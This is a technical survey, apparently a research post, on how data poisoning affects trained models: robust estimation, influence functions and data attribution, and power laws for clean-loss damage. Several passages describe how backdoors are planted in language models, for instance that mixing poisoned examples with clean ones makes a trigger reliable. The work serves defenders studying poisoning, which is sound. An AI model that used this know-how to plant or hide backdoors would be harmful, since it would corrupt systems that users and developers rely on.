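Even the mean of a Gaussian is hard to estimate robustly in many dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate is fast, but with 100 coordinates, 1% poison can shift each median by 0.0127, for a total Euclidean error of 0.127. Tukey's median, a more careful extension of the median to many dimensions, achieves the optimal rate, but the time needed even to approximate it grows exponentially with the dimension. *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a GAN can also achieve this rate.

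The second network in a GAN, the discriminator, scores each sample. In the simplest version, the distance between the data and the generator is the largest difference in average score that any allowed discriminator can produce between their samples. If the scores can be any function with values between 0 and 1, this is the total variation (TV) distance.

Minimising the TV is robust when the family of models includes the clean distribution P. Let M be the member of the family closest in TV to the poisoned distribution P_ε. P is within ε of P_ε, so M must be too, and the triangle inequality gives TV(M, P) ≤ 2ε. For the single Gaussian with 1% poison at 100, this guarantees a TV of at most 0.02, compared with 0.80 under maximum likelihood.

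In practice, a discriminator is a network that can represent only some functions. Gao and colleagues proved that a TV-type GAN with a very simple discriminator, a logistic regression, estimates a Gaussian mean at the optimal rate p/n ∨ ε². The original type of GAN, based on the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, also reaches this rate if its discriminator has a hidden layer and suitably limited weights. Without a hidden layer, a JS-type discriminator compares only the averages of the training and generated samples, so the generator matches the mean of the poisoned data.

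Gao and colleagues estimated the mean of a bell curve centred on 1 from data that included 20% poison centred on t. When the discriminator had no hidden layer, the estimate followed the contaminated mean, 0.8 + 0.2t, however far away the poison was. Adding a hidden layer kept the estimate near 1. Its error rose at first as t moved away from 1, then fell, because the discriminator could easily recognise distant poison.

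The optimal rate assumes that training finds the best solution, but training the TV-type GAN often does not. When the poison was centred on 10, its discriminator could get stuck and keep pushing the generator towards the poison. The JS-type GAN was easier to train.

The choice of distance also affects how much error the poison causes. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (Wang and Tan, 2021) bounds the error with unlimited data and an unrestricted discriminator. Minimising the TV gives an error of order ε, while the bound for the JS divergence and several others is of order √ε. With 1% poison, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1. The KL divergence, which maximum likelihood minimises, has no such guarantee. According to Wang and Tan, proofs of the optimal rate for related GANs rely on keeping the discriminator's output within a limit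 of about ε + √(p/n). They designed discriminators that are easier to optimise, and their TV-type version comes close to the optimal rate without that limit.

Wasserstein GANs measure the average distance samples must move, so moving 1% of the data a distance of 1,000 changes the result by 10. Liu and Loh report a proof by Wu and colleagues that a Wasserstein GAN is not optimal for estimating a Gaussian mean under Huber contamination. The problem is that poison can lie arbitrarily far from the clean data. Uppal and colleagues assume that all data lies in a bounded region, where poison causes a Wasserstein error of only order ε. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) instead handles distant poison by leaving a share ε of the training data out of the distance calculation.

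The Wasserstein GAN suits corruption that moves every sample slightly. Let ε now be the average distance moved. Liu and Loh proved that their version estimates a Gaussian mean with an error on the order of the larger of √(p/n) and ε, and that no method has a better rate. Their error bound doubles with each layer of the discriminator, so it is tighter for shallow discriminators.

Small movements can still matter when estimating a density at a single point. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the exact rate, derived with help from GPT-5 Pro. For a one-dimensional density with β = 1, the squared error is n^(−2/3) ∨ ε^(2/3). The second term follows from the bump argument. To build a bump of height h, the adversary moves an area of h² over a distance of about h, which is an average movement of h³. An average movement of ε therefore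 allows a bump of height about ε^(1/3), and a squared error of about ε^(2/3). With a million samples, an average movement of one millionth is enough for the corruption to match the sampling error. Ordinary smoothing with a suitable window is optimal here.

### Known families, low dimension and arbitrary poison

All of these limits concern the best possible method, and ordinary training can do far worse. They also do not predict the damage from a particular dataset. A lower bound shows that some combination of clean data and poison causes a given error, but other poison may be harmless. If Q equals P, for instance, the poison changes nothing.

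The guarantees also require the clean data to come from a known family of distributions, and nobody knows a comparable family for all the text on the web. In the main theorem of Gao and colleagues, the clean data is exactly Gaussian and the generator learns only a mean. They extend the result to the centre of any elliptical distribution, including those with much heavier tails. Uppal and colleagues cover smooth densities in general and show that some GAN achieves an error of order R(0) + ε for suitably smooth test functions, provided that training first smooths the data and then finds the exact optimum.

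The results for smooth densities are almost uninformative in high dimensions. In D dimensions, the clean L1 error for β = 1 is of order n^(−1/(2+D)). With D = 100 and a million samples, that is 0.87, and reaching 0.1 would take 10^102 samples. The formula implies that a large amount of poison would not change the rate, but only because the estimate is already useless without poison. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 dimensions. Image generators learn from far fewer samples than the formula requires, so images must have much more structure than smoothness.

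A defender who knows something about Q can do better than one who assumes arbitrary poison, which is the most pessimistic assumption. *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* (2025) considers data in which some exact values recur while the rest varies continuously. If the recurring values are the corruption, its method can estimate their share, separate them out and recover the clean density as the dataset grows. It also notes that methods built for arbitrary poison typically never converge to the clean distribution, often require ε to be known, and are less accurate than necessary when the data is clean.

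Recent work has extended robust estimation to more realistic models. For mixtures of bell curves, *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) converts a robust guarantee in TV into one in the Hellinger distance, which is more sensitive to differences where both densities are low. It also proves a lower bound. *Robust Score Matching* (2025) adapts score matching to data in which an adversary may have altered a share ε of the samples.

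*Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (2026) changes a diffusion model's training loss to limit the influence of unusual samples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 30% contamination, the change improved the FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, from 93.0 to 77.5. The ordinary denoising loss therefore leaves room for improvement, but the FID compares summary statistics of images and does not measure how close either model came to the minimax limit.

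## Can the effect of a small amount of poison be calculated from the clean model?

Robust statistics limits the damage from the worst possible poison. A defender who has particular poisoned samples, or can guess what they look like, can use linear response theory to estimate their effect on a particular model. The theory treats the poison as a small disturbance and uses the clean model to calculate how fast each behaviour starts to change as the poisoned fraction ε rises from zero.

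Let θ be the model's parameters, L_P(θ) its average loss on clean data and L_Q(θ) its average loss on poison. Training on the mixture minimises

(1−ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ).

At the minimum, θ_ε, the gradient is zero:

(1−ε)∇L_P(θ_ε) + ε∇L_Q(θ_ε) = 0.

This holds for every ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives

∇L_Q(θ₀) − ∇L_P(θ₀) + H·(dθ_ε/dε) = 0.

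Here θ₀ is the clean model, and the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_P at θ₀, which describes how steeply the clean loss curves upwards in each direction. Writing g for the difference between the two gradients and solving for the derivative gives the parameter shift:

θ_ε ≈ θ₀ − εH⁻¹g.

∇L_P is zero at the clean optimum, so g equals the gradient of the poison's loss. The poison pulls the parameters along −g, and they move furthest in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat.

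Let φ(θ) be any measured behaviour, such as the log-probability of a given answer. By the chain rule, it changes by

φ(θ_ε) − φ(θ₀) ≈ −ε·∇φ(θ₀)ᵀH⁻¹g.

Clean loss is an exception: its own gradient is zero at θ₀, so it changes only at order ε².

### An example with one parameter

In the mineral example, 90% of the clean documents on whether the mineral dissolves say "yes", and all the poisoned ones say "no". Here ε is the conditional poison share, the fraction of documents on this question that are poisoned. The example uses a model with a single parameter θ, the log-odds of "yes". The corresponding probability of "yes" is p, which is 0.9 for the clean model.

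The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is p − 1 for a document that says "yes" and p for one that says "no". The clean average is 0.9(p − 1) + 0.1p = p − 0.9, which is zero at p = 0.9. At that point the second derivative is H = p(1 − p) = 0.09 and the poison's gradient is g = 0.9, so θ shifts by −εg/H = −ε·0.9/0.09 = −10ε. The derivative of the log-probability of "no" is −0.9, so the linear estimate of its change is 9ε.

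The exact answer is available for comparison. The probability of "no" becomes 0.1 + 0.9ε, so its logarithm rises by ln(1 + 9ε).

| ε | Change in log-probability, linear | Change in log-probability, exact | Probability of "no", linear | Probability of "no", exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 24.6% | 19.0% |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.18 | 94.9% | 32.5% |
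| 50% | 4.50 | 1.70 | 900% | 55.0% |

The estimate is accurate only when ε is well below the clean probability of the answer, which is 10% here. If only one clean document in a thousand said "no", the linear estimate for 1% poison would be a rise of 9.99, but the true rise would be 2.40. Backdoors often produce outputs that are very rare in clean data, so this error is likely to matter for them.

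The error also depends on what φ measures. If φ is the probability of "no" instead of its logarithm, the linear estimate is 0.1 + 0.9ε, which is exact at every ε because this model is a faithful learner. Real networks may not behave so simply.

### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

If the poison is a single sample z in a dataset of n, the same calculation gives a change of about −(1/n)·∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the loss on that sample. This is an influence function. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning. To estimate the effect of many poisoned samples, a defender adds up their influences. The general task of tracing a model's behaviour to its training samples is called data attribution.

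H⁻¹ is difficult to compute. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10^18 entries, which would take up about four exabytes. Koh and Liang avoid storing H by using only its products with vectors, which can be calculated directly from the loss. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) points out that an exact calculation can still take more compute than retraining the model.

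*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's Hessian from two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10^12 entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. Other methods simplify further. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes TRAK as first compressing the gradients by random projection. Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and multiplies ∇φ by ∇ℓ(z) directly.

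A neural network's Hessian usually has no inverse, because some changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + γI, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a small positive number. The estimate can depend heavily on γ. Suppose that in one direction the curvature is 0.0001 and the poison's gradient is 0.01. With 1% poison, the undamped formula gives a shift of 1. With γ = 0.01, the shift is about 0.01, a hundred times smaller.

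According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), damped influence functions in neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the result of adjusting the trained network to the changed data while penalising large changes to its current outputs and parameters. Damped influence functions therefore do not really predict the result of retraining to a new optimum.

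### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids both the inverse Hessian and the assumption that training reaches an optimum. It gives each training sample a weight of 1 if the sample is in the dataset and 0 if it is not. Training is a fixed sequence of steps, and each step computes new parameters from the old ones and the weighted gradients of a batch of samples. The final behaviour is therefore a function of the sample weights. MAGIC works backwards from the last step to the first, using the chain rule to add up how much each sample's weight contributed to that behaviour at each step.

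The result is the exact derivative of one behaviour with respect to every sample's weight. Subtracting the sum of a group's derivatives from the behaviour's present value predicts its value after those samples are removed. In principle, the same derivative, taken with the poison's weights at zero, gives the effect of adding the poison. Each behaviour needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. This is practical for a defender investigating one suspicious behaviour, but not for thousands of test questions.

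Most tests of these methods use the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour across the subsets. They average the correlation over many test samples. A score of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent such test of MAGIC, with 300 models retrained for each share of removed data. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, uses 400 retrained models to compare MAGIC with methods that need less compute.

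| Retrained model | Test by | MAGIC | Influence-function approximations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 92 million parameters, 1% of data removed | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 0.995 | – |
| The same, 5% removed | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 0.996 | – |
| Image classifier, 10 million parameters, 1% removed | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 0.91 | – |
| The same, 5% removed | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 0.78 | – |
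| GPT-2, a small language model | Quirke and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.26 (EK-FAC), 0.18 (TrackStar) |
| Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, 1% removed | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 | No better than chance |
| Image classifier, 1% removed | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Quirke and colleagues also tested SOURCE, a compromise that divides the training run into a few segments and treats the Hessian as constant within each. It scored 0.39. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC also gets the size of the changes nearly right, whereas the raw predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK had the wrong order of magnitude.

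The high scores come from favourable conditions. Every language-model test in the table started from a pretrained model and covered only the fine-tuning data. MAGIC's tests also fix the random starting point and the order of the data, so they check predictions about how one particular training run would have gone. A developer who trains again with a new random seed gets a different model even from identical data.

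*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measures how much random seeds lower the scores of attribution methods. If λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of data, a method that predicts the average outcome perfectly has an expected correlation of 1/√(1 + λ/R) with the average of R retrained models. For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score 0.48 against single retrained models and 0.77 against averages of five. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, which gives 0.85 and 0.96. Random seeds therefore explain part of the low scores of influence functions on images, but much less on text.

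Removing random samples is also a milder change than adding poison. Suppose each sample shifts a behaviour by one unit, up or down at random. Removing 1,000 of them shifts it by about 32 units, because most of the effects cancel. Adding 1,000 poisoned samples that all shift it in the same direction changes it by 1,000 units. A linear estimate that works when 1% of the data is removed at random may therefore fail when 1% of the data is poisoned.

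Quirke and colleagues tested MAGIC on samples that were not chosen at random. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters and used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to its knowledge of a hazardous subject. Retraining without those tokens raised the loss on questions about the subject by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The experiment confirmed that MAGIC found influential tokens, but it did not test whether MAGIC predicted the size of the change correctly.

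The evidence for influence functions in language models is weaker. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and retrained them on controlled splits of the data. The samples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A defender who deletes the most influential samples may therefore delete clean ones and miss poison. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks. They attribute this to errors in approximating H⁻¹, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that parameters can change without a corresponding change in behaviour.

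### Learning the effect from many retrained models

Derivatives are unnecessary if one can retrain the model many times. *Datamodels* (2022) describes training models on many random subsets of a dataset and then fitting a linear regression. The regression predicts a model's behaviour on one test sample from ones and zeros that record which training samples were in its subset. Each training sample gets a coefficient, and the prediction for a new subset is the sum of the coefficients of its members.

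On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the predictions for new subsets matched the actual outputs almost perfectly. Each actual output was an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, which removes most of the noise from random seeds. Some subsets contained only half of the dataset, so the linear relationship held for far larger changes than the 1% or 5% in tests of MAGIC. MAGIC calculates the slope at the full dataset, whereas a datamodel fits a line across the whole range of subsets and can average out some of the curvature.

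A datamodel fitted on clean samples has no coefficients for poisoned ones, so a defender must include poisoned samples in the training subsets and retrain the model. The linear fit also applies to subsets like those used to estimate it, so if poison made up about 1% of every subset, the coefficients might not predict what happens when it makes up 20%.

### A Bayesian version without the Hessian

The Bayesian approach replaces the single optimum with a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior. Its density is proportional to exp(−nβL_P(θ)) times a prior, and a larger β gives more weight to parameters with a low loss. The predicted behaviour is ⟨φ⟩, the average of φ over the posterior.

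Let ΔL(θ) = L_Q(θ) − L_P(θ). Adding a fraction ε of poison multiplies the posterior weight of each θ by exp(−nβε·ΔL(θ)), so parameters that fit the poison relatively well gain weight. Differentiating the average at ε = 0 gives

d⟨φ⟩/dε = −nβ·Cov[φ, ΔL],

where the covariance is over the clean posterior. If the parameters near the clean model that fit the poison better also tend to make the answer "no" more likely, poisoning will make "no" more likely.

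*Structural Inference* (2025) applies this idea to a small language model. It calls the response a susceptibility, a term from physics, and defines it as the derivative above without the factor nβ. Kreer and colleagues use the same covariance for single training samples and call it the Bayesian influence function. When the optimum is sharp, the parameters vary around it with covariance H⁻¹/(nβ). Cov[φ, ΔL] is then about ∇φᵀH⁻¹g/(nβ), and the formula gives −∇φᵀH⁻¹g, as before. For real networks, Kreer and colleagues use a Gaussian prior to keep the posterior close to the trained model, and show that the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is then the damped influence function.

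To estimate the covariance, a program starts from the trained model and takes many small training steps with random noise added. It records φ and the loss on each sample as the parameters change. This works for any architecture and avoids inverting H, but the estimate depends on the step size, β and the width of the prior.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tested susceptibilities on the largest model so far, a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers by how much people would prefer them, and this one favoured long, heavily formatted answers. The team ran the calculation in reverse, as *Patterning* (2026) had tried on small models. They chose a change in the model's losses, solved for the weights of the 74,508 training pairs that should produce it, and retrained.

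As intended, accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on comparisons where the worse answer was longer or more formatted, and fell from 88% to 74% where the better answer was. But the reweighting also had an unintended effect. On harmless requests where the better answer was longer or more formatted, accuracy fell by 44 percentage points because the model now favoured short refusals. Wang and colleagues traced about two-thirds of this drop to 2,112 training pairs.

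The result supports the predicted direction of the effect more than its predicted size. Wang and colleagues say that they changed the weights by much more than a linear estimate can reliably handle, and they chose the strength of the change by trying several values. The same weights worked about equally well on models of 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, but much less well on a model from another family. A defender might therefore be able to estimate the direction of an effect on a small model and apply the estimate to a larger model in the same family.

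Tests that compare predictions with many retrained models are less favourable. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, Kreer and colleagues found that Bayesian influence functions did about as well as EK-FAC. On a language model with 14 million parameters, Bayesian influence functions scored 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain gradient similarity. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling the posterior of a language model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes the more basic point that a susceptibility describes an average over parameters near the present model, which can differ from what the network does when training continues.

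### Samples whose effects do not add up

Every estimate so far adds up the effects of individual samples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case where the effects are not additive. Fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to create a backdoor, but mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format created it reliably, both in language models and in an image classifier. The model learned from the clean examples that the unwanted behaviour belonged only with the trigger, which the poisoned examples alone had left ambiguous.

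If effects were additive, the clean examples would have to promote the backdoor by themselves, which is implausible because they contain no example of it. The result also means that lowering the poisoned fraction can strengthen the effect. A method that scores each sample separately could rate both groups as harmless even though they are dangerous together.

Repetition causes the opposite error, making the predicted effect too large. In the mineral example, the first few poisoned documents raise the log-probability of "no" at a rate of 9 per unit of ε, but at ε = 10% the rate has fallen to 4.7. *GRASP* (2026) notes that additive predictions are unreliable for any data with duplicates or clusters of similar documents. Poison often consists of near-copies. A set of 1,000 poisoned samples contains almost 500,000 pairs, so interactions that are negligible for any two samples can matter for the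 group.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that first-order estimates of the effect of removing a group of training points correlated well with the actual effects for many kinds of groups, even when the estimates were far off in size. The paper's analysis shows that this correlation depends on properties of the dataset and need not hold in general. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added second-order terms to account for interactions between the points in a group, which improved the correlation in linear models.

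Predictions can therefore correlate highly with the actual effects and still be much too large or too small. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that rank correlation stays the same if every prediction is ten times too large. That may not matter to a defender who only wants to know which samples to inspect first, but predicting whether a model will give a harmful answer 1% or 10% of the time requires getting the size of the effect right.

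Linear estimates also require the trained model to change gradually as the sample weights change. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures do not meet this condition, in which case no method that adds up individual effects can predict well, and such estimates fail completely when behaviour changes suddenly. They found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps before the attribution begins is enough to make training smooth, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

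## How fast does quality on clean data fall as the poisoned fraction grows?

According to linear response theory, a small poisoned fraction ε changes most behaviours in proportion to ε, but clean loss rises only as ε², because the clean model already minimises that loss. Halder and colleagues measured the rise by training language models from scratch on data with different amounts of poison. They found an exponent that is not a whole number, and they spend most of their paper looking for a theory that allows this.

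### A power law with a drifting exponent

The team trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, in the style of OLMo, an open family of language models. The clean data was English web text. Each poisoned sequence resembled a chat in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger. The reply was gibberish in one version of the experiment and French, where English would be expected, in the other. The team inserted these sequences at random points between clean documents. The poisoned share of all tokens is ε. Each poisoned model was compared with its matched clean model at the same stage of training, on about 1.6 million tokens of held-out clean text.

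The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

Δ(ε) ≈ C·ε^a.

Cutting the poisoned fraction tenfold cuts the damage tenfold if the exponent a is 1, about twentyfold if a is 1.3, and a hundredfold if a is 2.

Both C and a changed during training, and at the end of training both were higher in larger models. The exponent started near 1, then rose in the larger models and fell towards 0 in the smaller ones. An exponent near 0 would mean that the amount of poison hardly matters. The fits were more stable for the larger models, with both kinds of poison.

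Because C and a rise together, a larger model can be damaged more than a smaller one by heavy poisoning but less by light poisoning. For example, if a small model has C = 1 and a = 1 and a large one has C = 3 and a = 1.3, the large model is damaged more when ε is above 2.6% and less when it is below. The comparison across sizes is also flawed because the largest model was trained on 39.9 billion tokens, twice what the paper's own formula gives for its size. Its results therefore mix the effect of size with that of longer training.

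These experiments used more poison than backdoor research usually does. A backdoor's success seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports.

### Why a smooth loss gives ε²

Halder and colleagues prove a result they call the analyticity barrier. A function is analytic at a point if it equals a power series, with whole-number exponents only, near that point. They assume that the clean loss and the poison's loss are both analytic in the parameters, and that the clean model θ₀ is a minimum where the clean loss curves upwards in every direction. Then, for small ε, there is exactly one stationary point θ_ε near θ₀, and it is an analytic function of ε. To leading order, it is shifted from θ₀ by −εH⁻¹g, the same shift as in linear response theory.

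Let R be the loss on clean evaluation data and G its matrix of second derivatives at θ₀. If R also has its minimum at θ₀, its gradient there is zero, and the first term that remains is

R(θ_ε) − R(θ₀) ≈ (ε²/2)·gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g.

The corrections are of order ε³, ε⁴ and so on. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so for small changes, Δ has the same leading power of ε as the change in loss. An exponent such as 1.3 cannot occur in the limit of small ε, however complicated the network is.

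In the one-parameter model of the mineral, H and G are both 0.09 and g is 0.9, so the formula gives a rise in clean loss of 4.5ε². The exact rise is 0.0004 when 1% of the documents on this question are poisoned and 0.031 when 10% are, about 72 times as much. The formula gives a factor of 100, but it is less accurate at 10% poison, which is no longer small compared with the 10% of clean documents that say "no".

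### Where the premises can fail

The loss is probably smooth enough, because the networks in these experiments use smooth activation functions and the logarithm of a predicted probability is also smooth. The other premises are more doubtful.

One assumption is that the clean optimum exists at finite parameters. If every clean document said that the mineral dissolves, the best log-odds of "yes" would be infinite, and the barrier would not apply. A faithful learner would then lose −ln(1−ε), or about ε when ε is small. This linear rise occurs whenever the poison lies outside the support of the clean data. The damage is still an analytic function of ε, but its leading exponent is 1.

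With a faithful learner, the damage can also scale as a fractional power of ε. Let r again be Q(x)/P(x), and suppose that the share of clean samples with r above u falls as u^(−q), with q between 1 and 2. The chi-squared divergence is then infinite, so the formula (ε²/2)·χ²(Q‖P) fails. The quadratic approximation holds only for samples with r below about 1/ε. The average of r² over those samples grows as ε^(q−2) as ε shrinks, and multiplying by ε² gives damage of order ε^q. If q = 1.5, reducing the poisoned fraction tenfold reduces the damage by a factor of about 32.

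Exact copying explains the measured curves poorly because it barely raises the loss per token. If 10% of the documents are gibberish and a typical clean document has 400 tokens, the loss per token rises by only 0.0003.

Real training runs also stop early and use finite data, both of which break the assumption that the clean model minimises its evaluation loss. If that loss has a nonzero gradient at the clean model, a parameter shift of order ε changes the loss by order ε. When the number of training tokens is fixed, each poisoned token also replaces a clean one. Training on fewer clean examples raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to ε, even if the poison is otherwise harmless.

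The sum of a linear and a quadratic term can look like a fractional power. For example, Δ = ε + 20ε² is 0.028 at ε = 2%, 0.10 at 5% and 0.30 at 10%. A power law through the first and last values has an exponent of 1.47 and predicts 0.108 at 5%, which is 8% too high. Training noise could easily hide an error that small, so a fitted exponent between 1 and 2 is weak evidence that the underlying function is singular. An exponent below 1 is stronger evidence against this simple sum, because positive linear and quadratic terms cannot produce it.

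The last doubtful premise is that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction. In a direction with very low curvature, where the poison moves the parameters furthest, the ε² law holds only for extremely small ε. If a network has directions of ever lower curvature, the law may not hold for any practical amount of poison. Halder and colleagues base their explanation on this possibility.

### Heavy tails and a cutoff

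A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are common enough to contribute noticeably to averages. A learner that limits the influence of extreme values at some cutoff τ makes two kinds of error. It loses the part of the clean signal beyond the cutoff, which causes an error of order τ^(−β). Poison within the cutoff still affects it, which causes an error of order ε·τ^γ. Raising τ reduces the first error and increases the second.

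The two are of the same order when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The learned quantity is then wrong by about ε^(β/(β+γ)). Near its minimum the clean loss grows with the square of the error, so

damage ∝ ε^a, with a = 2β/(β+γ).

For example, if β and γ are both 1, the optimal cutoff is proportional to 1/√ε and the damage is proportional to ε. If the probability that clean data exceeds u falls as u^(−q) in the tail, clipping typically gives β = q − 1. As the tail gets thinner, β grows and a approaches 2, its value at the barrier.

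Halder and colleagues prove this law, but it holds only if the cutoff τ changes with ε in exactly this way. If τ is fixed, the learned parameters depend smoothly on ε, and the fractional exponent disappears. The exponent therefore describes a family of learners, each with a cutoff adjusted to its own amount of poison.

When γ = 1, the exponent is 2 − 2/q, which is also the rate in robust statistics for estimating the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity. An adversary can place a fraction ε of the data at a distance of about ε^(−1/q), where the clean tail also has probability of about ε. This moves the mean by ε^(1−1/q), and no method can distinguish the result from a slightly different clean distribution, so every method has a squared error at least of order ε^(2−2/q).

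### A regression model in which the amount of data changes the exponent

To obtain exact results, Halder and colleagues study their random coordinate model, which is linear regression in d dimensions with n samples. Each input is nonzero in a single, randomly chosen coordinate. The input's squared size is proportional to a heavy-tailed random number U, which exceeds t with probability t^(−q), where q > 1. A clean label equals the input's nonzero entry times a coefficient that is the same for every coordinate. A poisoned sample has an input of ordinary size, but its label is too high by an amount proportional to the cutoff τ.

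For each coordinate, the learner computes two sums over the samples, one of the squared inputs and one of the inputs times their labels, and clips each sample's contribution to each sum. It estimates the coefficient as the second sum divided by the first. Since each sample affects only one coordinate, the problem splits into d separate ones. Each coordinate gets n/d samples on average, and when d and n are large, its clean and poisoned counts are independent Poisson variables with means (1−ε)n/d and εn/d.

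If data is scarce, meaning that n/d stays fixed as ε shrinks, most coordinates receive no poison at all. A share of about εn/d receives one poisoned sample, and there are too few clean samples to outweigh it. The coefficient is then wrong by about τ, and the squared error is τ². Clipping adds an error of order 1 in the rare coordinates that contain a clean value beyond the cutoff, whose share is about τ^(−q). Leaving out constants, the total damage is

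τ^(−q) + ετ².

The best cutoff is of order ε^(−1/(q+2)), which gives damage of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

If data is ample, every coordinate receives many clean and many poisoned samples. The poison shifts each coefficient by only about ετ, clipping shifts each by about τ^(−(q−1)), and squaring comes after averaging:

(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)².

The best cutoff is now of order ε^(−1/q), and the damage is of order ε^(2−2/q).

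The table uses q = 2 and sets every constant to 1. The exponent is 1/2 when data is scarce and 1 when it is ample, so reducing the poisoned fraction tenfold reduces the damage by a factor of about 3.2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

| ε | Best cutoff, scarce data | Damage, scarce data | Best cutoff, ample data | Damage, ample data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 5.6 | 0.063 | 32 | 0.004 |
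| 0.01% | 10 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.0004 |

As q increases and the tails get thinner, the exponent approaches 2 with ample data but only 1 with scarce data. For q below about 1.24, however, scarce data has the higher exponent. In simulations with q between 1.5 and 4, the measured exponents followed both formulas. With q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the number of samples per coordinate decreased.

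The switch between the two laws happens where the average coordinate receives about one poisoned sample, at ε ≈ d/n. Extrapolating from high poison rates to rates below the switch can therefore underestimate the damage. Suppose q = 2 and the damage is 1% at the switch, which is at ε = 1%. At ε = 0.01%, the ample-data law predicts damage of 0.01%, but the scarce-data law, which applies there, gives 0.1%. Halder and colleagues accordingly warn that the power law they measured in language models may not extend to arbitrarily small ε.

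The model's fractional exponents also depend on the poison growing with the cutoff. If the false labels were wrong by a fixed amount, the learner would not need a cutoff, and the damage would be of order ε² with ample data and ε with scarce data. In the language-model experiments, the gibberish and French replies did not change with ε. The damage in the regression model is also avoidable. Its clean labels contain no noise, so when data is ample and less than half of it is poisoned, the median of label divided by input in each coordinate recovers the coefficient exactly. No method can improve on the exponent 2 − 2/q for the heavy-tailed mean, but in this regression the exponent results from choosing to clip and average.

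### Does training time act as a cutoff?

Ordinary language model training doesn't clip heavy-tailed statistics, but Halder and colleagues propose that limited training time has a similar effect. They approximate the loss late in training by a quadratic function, which has its own curvature λ in each direction of parameter space. After a further training time T, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the distance to the optimum in that direction. With T = 1,000, the fraction is 99.995% for a curvature of 0.01 and 9.5% for a curvature of 0.0001. Training is nearly complete in directions where 1/λ is well below T and has barely begun where 1/λ is well above T, so T acts as a cutoff on 1/λ.

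Longer training reduces the clean error that remains in the flat directions, but it also gives the poison time to move the parameters along them. Halder and colleagues assume power laws for how the remaining clean error and the poison's pull spread over these directions. The clean error then falls as T^(−β) and the poison's influence grows as T^γ, with β larger than γ. The extra clean loss at time T is the sum of four terms:

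- a term in ε from poison absorbed before the late stage began, which fades with T;
- a term in ε from the mismatch between training and evaluation loss, which grows as T^γ;
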